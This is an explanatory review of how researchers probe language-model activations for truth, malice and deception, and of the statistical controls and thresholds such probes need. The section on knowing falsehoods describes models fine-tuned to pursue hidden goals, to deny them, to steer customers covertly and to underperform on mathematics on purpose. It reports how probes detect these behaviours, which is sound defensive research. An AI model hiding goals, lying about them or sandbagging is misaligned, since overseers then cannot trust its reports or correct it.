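Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth and leaves its other words unchanged, so it is a good way to tell whether a probe detects truth or only the association of words such as "Paris", "capital" and "France". Levinstein and Herrmann used this test in 2024 on probes for the activations of LLaMA, an early open model from Meta. As Yetman reports, the probes classified statements from six datasets with accuracies between 72.2% and 97.3%. On negated versions, their accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance, even when the training data included all the corresponding positive statements and other negated ones. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned "some other feature that correlates well with truth on the training sets".

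Later work suggests that this conclusion depends on which layer is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained a separate probe at each layer on simple factual statements and tested it on their negations at the same layer. From layer 4 onwards the probes were almost perfect on the plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUC on the negated ones was close to 0. An AUC of 0 means that every false statement scores above every true one, so "Paris is not the capital of France" scores above "Rome is not the capital of France". The probes in these early layers were therefore responding to roughly whether the statement would be true without the "not". Probes in the middle layers generalised well to negation.

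Whether a probe generalises to negations may also depend on the language model. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) questions Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion and hypothesises that generalisation depends more on the model than on the probe. To test this, it trains four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tests them on negations that contain the same knowledge, using models from Llama-2-7B to the more capable Llama-3.1-70B. The results from different layers already suggest that the probe isn't the only factor, since the same training method succeeded or failed depending on which activations it received. If the hypothesis is right, the failure on LLaMA is weaker evidence about truth probes in general than it first appeared. Even a probe that passes the test may be responding to some property other than truth that also reverses when someone adds "not".

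### Word counts and malicious requests

Researchers also train probes to detect malicious requests. To find out how much of this task requires a language model's activations, *False Sense of Security* (2025) gave the same training and test texts to Naive Bayes classifiers, a simple method that predates language models by decades. The score of such a classifier is

s(x) = log [P(malicious) / P(harmless)] + Σ n(word) × log [P(word | malicious) / P(word | harmless)]

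where n(word) is the number of times a word appears in the text, and the sum runs over all the words. Each word adds to the score if it is more common in malicious requests and subtracts from it if it is more common in harmless ones. The method ignores grammar and, when it counts single words, also their order. Other versions count pairs or triples of neighbouring words.

Counting single words and pairs gave accuracies of 84% to 100% across combinations of datasets, mostly above 95%, which was close to the accuracy of the probes. *False Sense of Security* infers that the probes, like the word counts, appear to rely on surface patterns. That goes somewhat beyond these results, because two classifiers can give the same answers for different reasons. But high accuracy on these datasets is not evidence that a probe responds to malice, because counting words can achieve it too.

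A better test would use texts for which the word counts are misleading, such as a harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer program. If the probe gives such questions low scores and the word counts give them high ones, alarming vocabulary alone can't explain the probe's responses.

### Deception probes

The same problem is worse for a deception detector, because researchers disagree about which texts should count as positive cases. A set of false statements is not the same as a set of deceptive ones. It can include a lie that an actor recites on stage, which deceives nobody, and it leaves out the carefully chosen truths a salesman can use to deceive a customer.

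*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception and found that they differed mainly in their training data. Some of the data consisted of true and false statements, both plain and negated. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead used scientific facts, each presented once as the words of an honest speaker and once as those of a dishonest one. They trained their probe on the activations at all but the last five tokens of each fact. Researchers present some of the eight as deception probes, although they are often effectively trained to detect lies.

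Pairs of instructions have the clear advantage that the fact is the same in both conditions, so a probe can't succeed by counting the fact's words. But in the training data, deception always coincides with an instruction to be dishonest, and therefore with playing a part. The probe could respond to either of these instead of to deception.

*Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence for misalignment in AI systems, tested this on the finished probes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. It used texts that had features typical of deceptive ones but no deceptive intent. The probes often had high false-alarm rates, and frequently responded to harmless sarcasm and recitation. *Position* concludes that they were sensitive to surface cues and framing, and failed to distinguish falsehood from the intention to deceive.

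*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) interprets similar probes almost the opposite way. It also reports false alarms on responses that are not deceptive, but argues that pairs of instructions capture deceptive intent rather than patterns specific to the content. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance. We would expect this whether the probes had learned intent or whatever framing the instructions set up, so the figure doesn't favor either interpretation.

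They also found that deception might not be a single target. Their best universal probe improved AUC by only 0.032, whereas matching probes to particular types of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger gain comes from choosing the best probe for each type after seeing the results, although tests on synthetic data suggested that researchers could achieve it without seeing the results if they knew the type. If different types of deception leave different traces in the activations, a deception probe may have found any of several concepts.

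### Labelling falsehoods instead

Because deception involves intent, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, chose a narrower target. They label "knowing falsehoods", which are statements that a model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the earlier text contains clear evidence for it;
- the model would say it in the absence of some pressure to say otherwise;
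- the model does well on training data that it could not have learned without taking it to be true.

Under this definition, a true statement can be a knowing falsehood if the model believes it is false, but not merely because it is misleading.

Most of their 163,016 training transcripts rely on the first condition. A typical one contains an accurate or inaccurate answer, followed by a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". This produces four cases:

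| First answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Honest | Knowing falsehood |
| Inaccurate | Knowing falsehood | Honest |

If the four cases are equally common, neither the first answer nor the reply predicts the label by itself, and neither does a weighted sum of the two. A linear probe can therefore succeed on all four cases only if the network has already combined the two. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for the length of the transcript and the number of messages. When testing a probe, they often subtracted its score for "No" from its score for "Yes" after the same text, which cancels anything the text adds to both scores.

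The most striking test used models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. When two models with different goals both deny having the first model's goal, the first is lying and the second is being honest. Once the models' written reasoning was removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a classifier could not have separated them by counting words. A probe with access to many layers and tokens still separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995.

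It did less well on some of the other models. Of the eight that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, the AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five, 0.81 and 0.83 on two, and only 0.63 on one, which was trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose. They argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denials are honest and the labels are wrong. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour in the text, the AUC rose to 0.93.

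Hollinsworth and colleagues explain another result in a similar way. One model steered business customers towards a fictional company called Bird Labs but behaved normally with customers on the free tier. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials of a hidden goal when it was talking to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to free customers. The researchers suggest that the persona the model adopts for free customers "believes" that it has no hidden goal.

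Both explanations are plausible, but if researchers can always explain a miss by saying that the model did not really hold the belief, the probe can never be wrong, and Fodor's problem returns. The mathematics model is the more convincing case because there was evidence beyond the probe's low score. Hollinsworth and colleagues added the example of the hidden behaviour and also used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

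The successes might also have another explanation. Each model had learned to deny its own goal, so the probe might have been responding to that learned denial. Another of their tests is less open to this objection. They selected multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint pointing to a different answer. They ran each prompt up to 16 times to get cases where the model followed the hint and cases where it didn't. The same kind of probe distinguished the two almost perfectly in all but the smaller models.

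None of this has eliminated false alarms. In long runs where a model worked as an agent on a computer, the probes produced too many when the follow-up question was general, so Hollinsworth and colleagues had to ask specifically whether the model had taken actions towards a hidden side task.

### Correlational information and contrast sets

Yetman accepts that Levinstein and Herrmann raised a legitimate concern, but he thinks probes remain useful. If every kind of probe fails, this is strong evidence that the activations contain no information about truth or anything that correlates with it. If a probe succeeds, the activations carry at least correlational information about truth, even if only through some other property. He compares this to cells in the primary visual cortex, which respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, although the brain treats the information they carry as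 being about objects.

This reply is correct but incomplete, because the amount of information depends on the collection of texts. Yetman measures it as mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one thing from learning another. Suppose that half the statements in a collection are true, half are commonly said, and the activations track only what is commonly said. If the two properties always coincide, the activations carry 1 bit of information about truth, the most possible for a yes-or-no question. If 5% of the statements are true but not commonly said, and another 5% are commonly said but false, the activations carry about 0.53 bits. If each of those groups makes up 25% of the statements, the activations carry no information about truth.

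An animal's brain relies on a connection between patterns of light and objects that holds throughout the animal's life, whereas a labelled dataset doesn't guarantee such a connection. Yetman does not think that information is enough for representation, since he also asks whether the system can exploit it and whether the state helps to cause the relevant behaviour. His reply therefore supports using probes as evidence, but not defining content by their responses.

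Contrast sets are the most direct way to strengthen that evidence. A contrast set is a group of test items chosen so that the intended concept and a rival predict different responses, such as a statement and its negation, or the same denial from two models. One kind of item is enough to exclude a simple rival, but excluding mixtures of cues may require the researcher to vary every cue independently. With 5 yes-or-no cues there are 32 combinations, and with 10 there are 1,024.

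No finite number of tests can reduce the candidates to one. If a network has 1,000 possible inputs and a researcher tests 900 of them, 2¹⁰⁰ different sets of inputs fit all the results. Most of these sets are too arbitrary to take seriously as concepts, but a few rivals are natural and very hard to exclude. For example, "believed by well-informed people" is a rival to "true". The two differ only on claims that well-informed people get wrong, and the researcher who labels those claims will usually get them wrong too.

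## Does a successful probe tell us about the network or about the probe?

Training is another reason, besides rival concepts, to doubt a successful probe. A researcher trains the probe on labelled examples, so it may have learned to compute the property itself, from activations in which the network had done little of that computation.

### Fitting any labels at all

A linear probe can reproduce every possible labelling of n points in d dimensions if n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, meaning that they do not line up by coincidence, with three on one line or four in one plane. To see why, code each label yᵢ as +1 or −1 and look for a probe whose scores equal the labels exactly:

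w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1, …, n

These are n linear equations in d + 1 unknowns, the d numbers in w and the number b. If n is at most d + 1 and the points are in general position, a solution exists for any labels. In two dimensions, for example, a line can separate three such points in all 8 possible ways. For four points at the corners of a square, a line can produce only 14 of the 16 possible labelings, because no line has two opposite corners on one side and the other two on the other.

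Fitting a linear probe to one Llama-3.1-8B activation from each of 450 prompts involves 450 equations and 4,097 unknowns. The probe can therefore fit any binary labelling of the prompts, including one chosen by tossing a coin. Near-perfect training accuracy is also common in practice. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) fitted linear classifiers to part-of-speech labels using activations from five language models. The classifiers reproduced all the training labels for four of the models and 99.97% of them for the fifth.

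Testing on new texts solves this problem. A probe that has memorised coin tosses gets only about half of the new ones right. Aiersilan's result was about 66 correct out of 80, which guessing would match less than once in 100 million attempts. Researchers can also measure how accurate a probe would be by chance. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of language models in some runs and trained linear probes to detect the alteration. On held-out data, the probes were right 95.8% of the time for one model and 75.0% for another. Ferrara then shuffled the labels and refitted the probes 200 times, and no refit reached those figures.

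A probe that stores a separate value for each word can do well on new sentences if those words appeared in its training data. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) describes this happening in tasks about pairs of numbers. The test pairs did not occur in the training data, but the individual numbers did. Probes scored 0.86 to 0.89 even on an untrained language model, probably by learning a value for each number from its token. The paper therefore does not count these results as evidence that the model encodes the comparison.

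### Activations contain whatever the text contains

If a probe works on new texts, this suggests that the activations contain information about the property. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that we could have known this without training a probe.

Write X for the text, h(X) for its activations and Y for the property, and let I(Y; X) be the mutual information between Y and X. The argument has three steps:

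1. No computation on the text can add information about Y, a theorem called the data-processing inequality. So I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; h(X)).
2. If no two texts produce the same activations, the text can in principle be recovered from the activations. Recovering it is also a computation, so I(Y; h(X)) ≥ I(Y; X).
3. Both inequalities hold only if the two quantities are equal. The activations therefore contain exactly as much information about Y as the text does.

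The assumption in step 2 is mild. There are infinitely many more possible vectors than possible texts, so two texts are extremely unlikely to share a vector. Pimentel and colleagues ignore the fact that real computers round their numbers, but rounding still leaves more than enough possible vectors. An activation of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, while about 1,700 bits are enough to specify any text of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000.

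*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, rounding aside, a transformer with random weights almost certainly gives every text a different activation. The activation therefore contains information about every property of the text, including whether its number of letters is prime. If containing information about a property were enough to represent it, a language model would represent whether a text has a prime number of letters, and so would a network that has learned nothing.

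Pimentel and colleagues argue that if we want to measure mutual information, we should use the most accurate probe we can find, however complicated. A probe's average error on new data, measured in bits, gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, it is a false dichotomy to ask whether the activations encode the property or the probe has learned the task. But they also point out that we would learn only about language from a perfect probe, since its result would be the same for any network that preserves the text.

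Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They probed BERT, an early transformer, for parts of speech in eleven languages, and compared it with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In English, a word's part of speech has 3.61 bits of uncertainty. The probe reduced this to 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. BERT did better in only five of the languages, and in Turkish it did worse by 0.13 bits. By the data-processing inequality, doing worse should be impossible, because BERT's activations also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and recommend that researchers study how easy information is to extract instead of whether it is there. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) follows this suggestion with a measure of information that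 depends on how much data the probe was trained on and does not obey the data-processing inequality.

### Information that a given probe can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a similar puzzle about encryption. An encrypted message contains as much information about an enemy's plans as the original does, but only somebody who can decrypt it can use that information. They therefore define information relative to a family V of permitted predictors. For each predictor f in V, let f(y | x) be the probability it gives to the value y after receiving x. Then

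H_V(Y | X) = the smallest average of −log₂ f(Y | X) that any f in V achieves

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

where H_V(Y) is the same minimum for predictors that receive no input. I_V is the usable information, the number of bits by which the input helps the best predictor in the family. If V contains every possible function, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, it measures what linear probes can decode.

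Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network computes. Suppose that two entries in an activation, a and b, are each 0 or 1 at random, and that Y is 1 when they differ. No weighted sum of a and b predicts Y better than a guess, so the usable information is 0 bits for linear probes. It is 1 bit for the family of all functions. If the next layer computes a new entry c, which is 1 when a and b differ, a linear probe on c also gets 1 bit. The new layer adds no information about Y, but it makes the existing information available to a linear probe. The transcripts that Hollinsworth and colleagues used for their lie probes had the same structure.

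Under this definition, a claim about information is incomplete until someone specifies the family. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative" for this reason. This is awkward for the constitutive reading, on which a detector's responses determine what the network represents, because two researchers with different families would have to assign different contents to the same activation, and neither would be wrong. On the evidential reading, the obvious choice is the family that the rest of the network belongs to. Linear probes are a reasonable approximation for a transformer, whose modules begin with weighted sums, but an MLP computes more than a weighted sum, so the network may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

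Larger families also require more data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in an estimate of usable information. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, and it grows with the family's ability to fit random noise. The equations for the 450 prompts measured that ability in a simple case.

### Control tasks

The best-known attempt to separate the probe's contribution from the network's is Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, and trained probes to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word had. They then trained the same kind of probe on a control task, which was to predict a random tag that they had assigned to each word in the vocabulary and kept the same in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned the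 random tags, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Memorisation also works on new sentences, because most of their words occur in the training data.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. On ELMo's first layer they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
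| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP's accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo, because the MLP did almost as well on meaningless tags. The linear probe's accuracy is stronger evidence, though that probe also memorised a great deal. The probes also made different mistakes. The MLP often labelled a singular name such as "Environmental Systems" as plural, perhaps because it detected a proper noun and a final "s" separately and combined them itself.

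Pimentel and colleagues object that a control task penalises memorisation, although knowing a language involves memorising many words. They also note that a simple lookup table would be an almost ideal probe for the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that accuracy on random labels comes only from the probe. Its probe, which adds a prompt to the language model's input, scored 74.48% on random tags. This made it the least selective probe by the selectivity measure, while the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's own results also give reason to doubt the assumption, because the same linear probe got 71.2% of random tags right on ELMo's first layer but only 65.2% on its second. The network affects this score by making words easier or harder to identify.

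### Measuring the cost of a probe

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure of how much effort a probe needs. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In one version, they proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the labels for the first 0.1% of the data, with no attempt at compression.
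2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block of labels. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels.

The total is the description length. It is short if the probe learns an accurate rule from few examples, and long if the probe has to memorise thousands of words before it can predict well.

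Description length favoured the real tags over the random ones, as expected, even when accuracy didn't. On ELMo's starting word vectors, a large MLP got 93.7% of the real tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the real tags took 173 kilobits to send, and the random ones took 302. On the first layer the gap was wider, at 96 kilobits against 515. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the starting vectors with ten probe designs. Accuracy favoured the random tags in eight of them, but description length favoured the real tags in all ten.

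Their method still depends on the probe and training procedure, which Alice and Bob must agree on in advance. It also measures only how easily a probe can learn the labels, so it cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly said" in a dataset where the two labels coincide.

### How researchers use these controls now

The same limitation applies to selectivity, which remains a standard check in 2026. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property. That claim is too strong, since a probe for common sayings would also do far better on its labels than on random ones. High selectivity makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for a probe's success but leaves other explanations open.

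Some recent studies adapt their controls to the specific cue that might mislead the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting position. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat this second control in all 50 cases, by an average AUC of 0.284 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, which is good evidence that they detect more than position.

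*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses a baseline that has no access to the network. For one of its datasets on moral judgements, a probe counts as successful only if it beats a classifier based on word frequencies by at least 10 percentage points. The same requirement would have been useful in evaluating the probes for malicious requests, which did little better than word counts.

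### Probing untrained networks

If a probe succeeds equally well on a network with random weights, the network's training can't explain its success. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for how many they ran. *Dead Salmons* produces similar results with a BERT model whose weights are all random. A simple probe on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews predicted better than chance whether each sentence was positive or negative.

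Probes can succeed on untrained networks because random weights preserve much of the information in a text. Similar inputs still tend to produce similar activations, and a probe can learn to recognise many of the words. How much a probe can decode from an untrained network varies widely with the property. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), which studied a network that designs molecules, linear probes for every chemical property did nearly as well on an untrained copy. By contrast, *Inside the Loop* (2026) gave transformers a task that requires following a chain of steps, and found that probes for the steps performed at chance on an untrained transformer.

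| Source | What the probe predicts | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and Liang | Part of speech | 96.3% | 97.2% (layer 1), 96.6% (layer 2) |
| Voita and Titov | Type of phrase | 77.6% | 86.4% (layer 1) |
| *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* | Drug-likeness of a molecule | 0.581 | 0.586 |
| *Inside the Loop* | Steps in a chain | Within 0.008 of chance | Well above chance |

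The "untrained" versions of ELMo in the top two rows kept its trained word vectors and had random weights only in the layers above, which partly explains why they did so well.

The trained network behind the third row can design good molecules and the untrained one can't, so training changed something. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* concludes that its probes are insensitive to what training accomplished, and so provide no evidence of learned chemistry. That is more careful than concluding that the network has no such knowledge. A trained language model certainly uses the identity of the words in its input, even though a probe can decode this from an untrained model too. A network can therefore represent a property even if a probe decodes it equally well from an untrained network. If the probe does better on the trained network, that shows training made the property easier to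 decode.

The result can also depend on the strength of the signal. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes decoded an artificial change injected into a 32-billion-parameter model's activations. Their accuracy rose from 18.3% before the model's training to 76.9% after it had trained on 8.4 billion tokens. Doubling the injection's strength raised the accuracy before training to 30.5%.

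Some of the results for language models could also be checked by probing an untrained copy of the network. Goel and colleagues found a jump in AUC after a single layer, but part of that jump might occur in any network whose attention modules bring information about earlier words to the last token. Testing the untrained copy would show how large that part is.

### Linear or more powerful probes?

Researchers who prefer linear probes argue that with a simple classifier, less of the result is due to the probe. Those who prefer more powerful probes reply that a network need not store a concept linearly. Zhou and Srikumar add that activations from different models may need different classifiers, so a comparison that uses only linear probes can be unfair to some models. Hewitt and Liang found some support for both sides when they probed ELMo for the grammatical links between words. An MLP identified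 92.3% of the links and a simpler, bilinear probe identified 89.0%. But the MLP also scored 93.0% on the control task, while the bilinear probe scored 82.4%.

Othello-GPT is a network that receives a list of Othello moves and predicts which moves are legal next. Researchers first found that nonlinear probes could decode whether each square was black, white or empty, while linear probes did badly. Neel Nanda then found that linear probes worked well if the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was. A piece's colour depends on whose piece it is and whose turn it is, just as Y depended on whether a and b differed. The nonlinear probes had been computing colour from these two facts, which the network made available separately. Their success suggested the wrong account of how the network tracked the board, and the failure of the linear probes was a clue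 to the right one.

Sutter and colleagues show what happens if researchers place no limit on the function that reads the activations. They studied alignment maps, which are used in experiments that change a network's activations, but probes have a closely parallel problem. An alignment map converts an activation into a new set of variables, some of which are supposed to correspond to a variable in a simple algorithm. The researcher replaces those variables with their values for another input, converts the full set back into an activation, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

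Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, a suitable map exists for any algorithm and any network that solves the same task. They assume, among other things, that activations preserve the whole input, as in the argument from the data-processing inequality, and that at every layer some activation would produce each possible output. A sufficiently complicated map can then, in effect, compute the answer from the input and select an activation that produces it.

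They also trained such maps on language models. In one task, the model reads a short text in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The text stops just before the recipient's name, which should be "Juana". With nonlinear maps, the algorithm's predictions were correct 100% of the time even for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. But with linear maps, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own as one model trained, and only approached 100% at the end.

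Sutter and colleagues can't formally justify this argument for linear maps, though they find it tempting. The linear maps also sometimes did better than the model, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task. In another of their experiments, the nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. It had apparently learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading the model. Requiring a probe to work on new words, and not only on new sentences, may therefore be a better safeguard than requiring it to be linear.

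### When a probe finds nothing

Yetman argued that if every kind of probe fails, the activations probably contain no information about the property. The inference is sound, but nobody can try every kind of probe. The data-processing argument implies that some function of the activations would succeed if the text gives any information about the property. A failed probe therefore shows only that one family of probes, trained on a given amount of data, did not find the property at one place in the network.

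Every linear probe is a special case of some more powerful probe, so the more powerful family can use at least as much information. If a linear probe succeeds, a sufficiently well-trained MLP could too, and it might work even where a linear probe fails. An MLP's failure counts against linear probes as well only if the MLP had plenty of data. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeated one of its low results with an MLP to check whether the linear probe was too limited. In one layer of a transformer, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the MLP 0.525. The MLP's slightly lower score is consistent with the theory, which concerns the best probe in each family, because training may not find that probe.

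Many failures have a simpler explanation, which is that few of the texts contained any evidence of the property. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, analyse probes for demographic information, such as gender. Suppose that a fraction α of the texts contain a marker such as "he" or "she", that the remaining texts are neutral, and that the network separates the two kinds of marker perfectly. A probe can then rank a pair of texts correctly unless both are neutral, in which case it can only guess. Their formula for the highest possible AUC becomes

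AUC = 1 − (1 − α)² / 2

The highest AUC a probe for gender can reach is 1 if every text has a gender marker, about 0.76 if 30% do, and about 0.60 if 10% do. Even a nonlinear probe cannot do better, because the neutral texts contain no information about gender. In tests on six language models, Hai and Li found AUCs of about 1.0 when all the texts had markers and 0.55 to 0.75 in more realistic collections. The lower figures do not mean that the models encoded gender less clearly.

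With few texts, an AUC this close to 0.5 is hard to distinguish from chance. Hai and Li derive the smallest fraction of marked texts that a test on n texts can reliably detect:

α* ≈ 2.05 (z₁ + z₂) / (s√n)

Here s is the distance between the two groups of marked activations, in units of the spread within each group, and z₁ + z₂ is about 2.5 for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With s = 8, at the low end of what they measured, 100 texts are enough only if at least 6% of them have markers. If fewer do, they recommend reporting that the test was underpowered rather than that the model is unbiased.

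A null result is more informative if the researcher says how large an effect the test could have missed. Ferrara does this for a different kind of detector, in which the language model answers whether somebody has altered its activations. The models' answers had an AUC of 0.5007, and a statistical test showed that any real advantage over chance was smaller than 0.15 percentage points. The same procedure gave an AUC close to 1.0 for a model fine-tuned to report such changes, so it could detect the ability when it was present.

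Probes can pass a similar check if they succeed on one network and fail on another. In *Inside the Loop*, probes detected the steps of the chain in trained transformers. But in one 32-layer transformer that never learned the task, they detected at most the first step, and only from layer 27 onwards. Because the same kind of probe worked on other networks, its failure here is reasonable evidence that the later steps were not available to that kind of probe in this network.

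## How do the threshold and design of a probe change what it finds?

Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a threshold, a method for fitting the direction, a set of negative examples, and which layers and tokens to read. These choices can completely change which inputs trigger the probe, even though the network itself stays the same.

### One detector with three thresholds

Psychologists study thresholds with signal detection theory, which separates how well a detector tells two kinds of case apart from how readily it responds. Suppose that a detector's scores follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) for each kind of text. The average score is 0 for texts without the concept and 2 for texts with it, and the standard deviation, or spread, is 1 for both. The distance between the two averages, measured in spreads, goes by the name d′ ("d-prime"), so here d′ is 2. If 1% of texts have the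 concept, the detector gives these results on 10,000 texts:

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.1% | 16 | 13 | 54% |

*Neuroscience and Philosophy* describes the threshold as the decision stage of a detection task and notes that it is independent of d′. Raising the threshold from 1 to 3 does not change any score or activation.

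On the constitutive reading, though, the represented concept has changed twice, from a set of 1,655 texts to one of 275 and then to one of 29. In the largest set, 95% of the texts lack the concept the researcher was looking for. Nothing in the network makes one of the three thresholds the right one for a probe, although a neuron or an SAE feature may have a built-in cut-off at zero.

The evidential reading handles the example better. On this reading, a response is evidence for the concept to the extent that it is more likely with the concept than without it. We can measure this by dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate. The ratio is about 5 at a threshold of 1, 22 at 2 and 118 at 3, so a higher threshold makes each response stronger evidence. It also makes the lack of a response weaker evidence that the concept is absent, since at a threshold of 3 the detector fails to respond to 84%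 of the texts that have the concept.

### Thresholds set by costs

Animals face a similar trade-off. *The selective advantage of representing correctly* (Nanay, 2023) compares two mice. The first runs away whenever anything approaches, including the shadow of a plane. The second runs only from things that smell like a cat and have visible whiskers. The first mouse is wrong most of the time, but the second will probably die the first time it meets a cat without whiskers. Where such cats are common, natural selection favours the first mouse, even though it makes more mistakes. Where food is scarce and running burns a lot of energy, it may favour the second.

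To explain the trade-off, Nanay uses a distinction from Godfrey-Smith's *Signal, Decision, Action* (1991) and his later work. A system for producing beliefs has high "Cartesian" reliability if its beliefs are usually true, and high "Jamesian" reliability if it usually produces a belief when there is something to believe:

Cartesian reliability = Pr( p | belief that p )

Jamesian reliability = Pr( belief that p | p )

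A detector's Cartesian reliability is its precision, and its Jamesian reliability is its hit rate. Improving one tends to worsen the other, and the best balance depends on the environment. If food is scarce and everything that looks like food is edible, an animal needs high Jamesian reliability. If food is plentiful but many poisonous things look like it, Cartesian reliability matters more.

In the example with normal curves, we can calculate the best threshold exactly. A score of x is e^(2x − 2) times as likely with the concept as without it. If b is the base rate, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, responding is worthwhile when

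b × e^(2x − 2) × M > (1 − b) × F

so the best threshold is

τ = 1 + ½ ln[ (1 − b)F / (bM) ]

At a base rate of 1%, the best threshold is 1 if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, 2 if it is about 13 times as bad, and 3 if it is about 1.8 times as bad. Three researchers who agree on every fact about the network could therefore choose different thresholds for the same probe because they disagree about how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

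This counts against defining content by responses, and also against saying that a state represents whatever it correlates with best. On either view, the jumpy mouse's state means something like "a thing is approaching". But the mouse has such a low threshold because of cats, since failing to detect one is so dangerous. The other mouse's higher threshold also reflects the risk from cats, in a place where that risk is smaller or running away has greater drawbacks. If both mice's states are about cats, the threshold affects only how often each mouse is wrong about them.

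The jumpy mouse's state could be read as "possibly a cat" or "worth running from", which would make it nearly always correct. This reading is consistent, but it oddly makes the state's content depend on the threshold. If food became scarce and the descendants of the jumpy mice evolved a higher threshold, their state would have a new content, even though their eyes, their noses and the local cats had not changed.

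The comparison with mice applies to a network only if some later part of the network responds when an internal score passes a threshold. Training might then have set that threshold according to how much different mistakes hurt performance on the network's task. A probe's threshold reflects only how much those mistakes matter to the researcher.

### How researchers choose thresholds

Goel and colleagues derived three thresholds for each of their probes for planted errors. The default, Youden's threshold, maximises the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. The conservative threshold is the score that 99% of the error-free texts fall below, and the loose threshold is 0.7 times the default. Their probes separated texts with and without planted errors so well that the default and conservative thresholds nearly coincided. The choice of threshold matters far more when a probe separates the texts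 less well.

Google's researchers put explicit weights on different mistakes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the text that users send to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on a validation set, which contained different prompts from the training and test sets:

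weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weight

Kramár and colleagues set the probe's threshold using a weight for each kind of error: 50 for a false alarm on an ordinary request, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a "hard negative", a harmless question about cybersecurity that resembles an attack. They wanted the probe almost never to flag ordinary users, but thought it acceptable to flag an occasional hard negative. The validation set contained no hard negatives, so the threshold depended only on the weights of 50 and 5.

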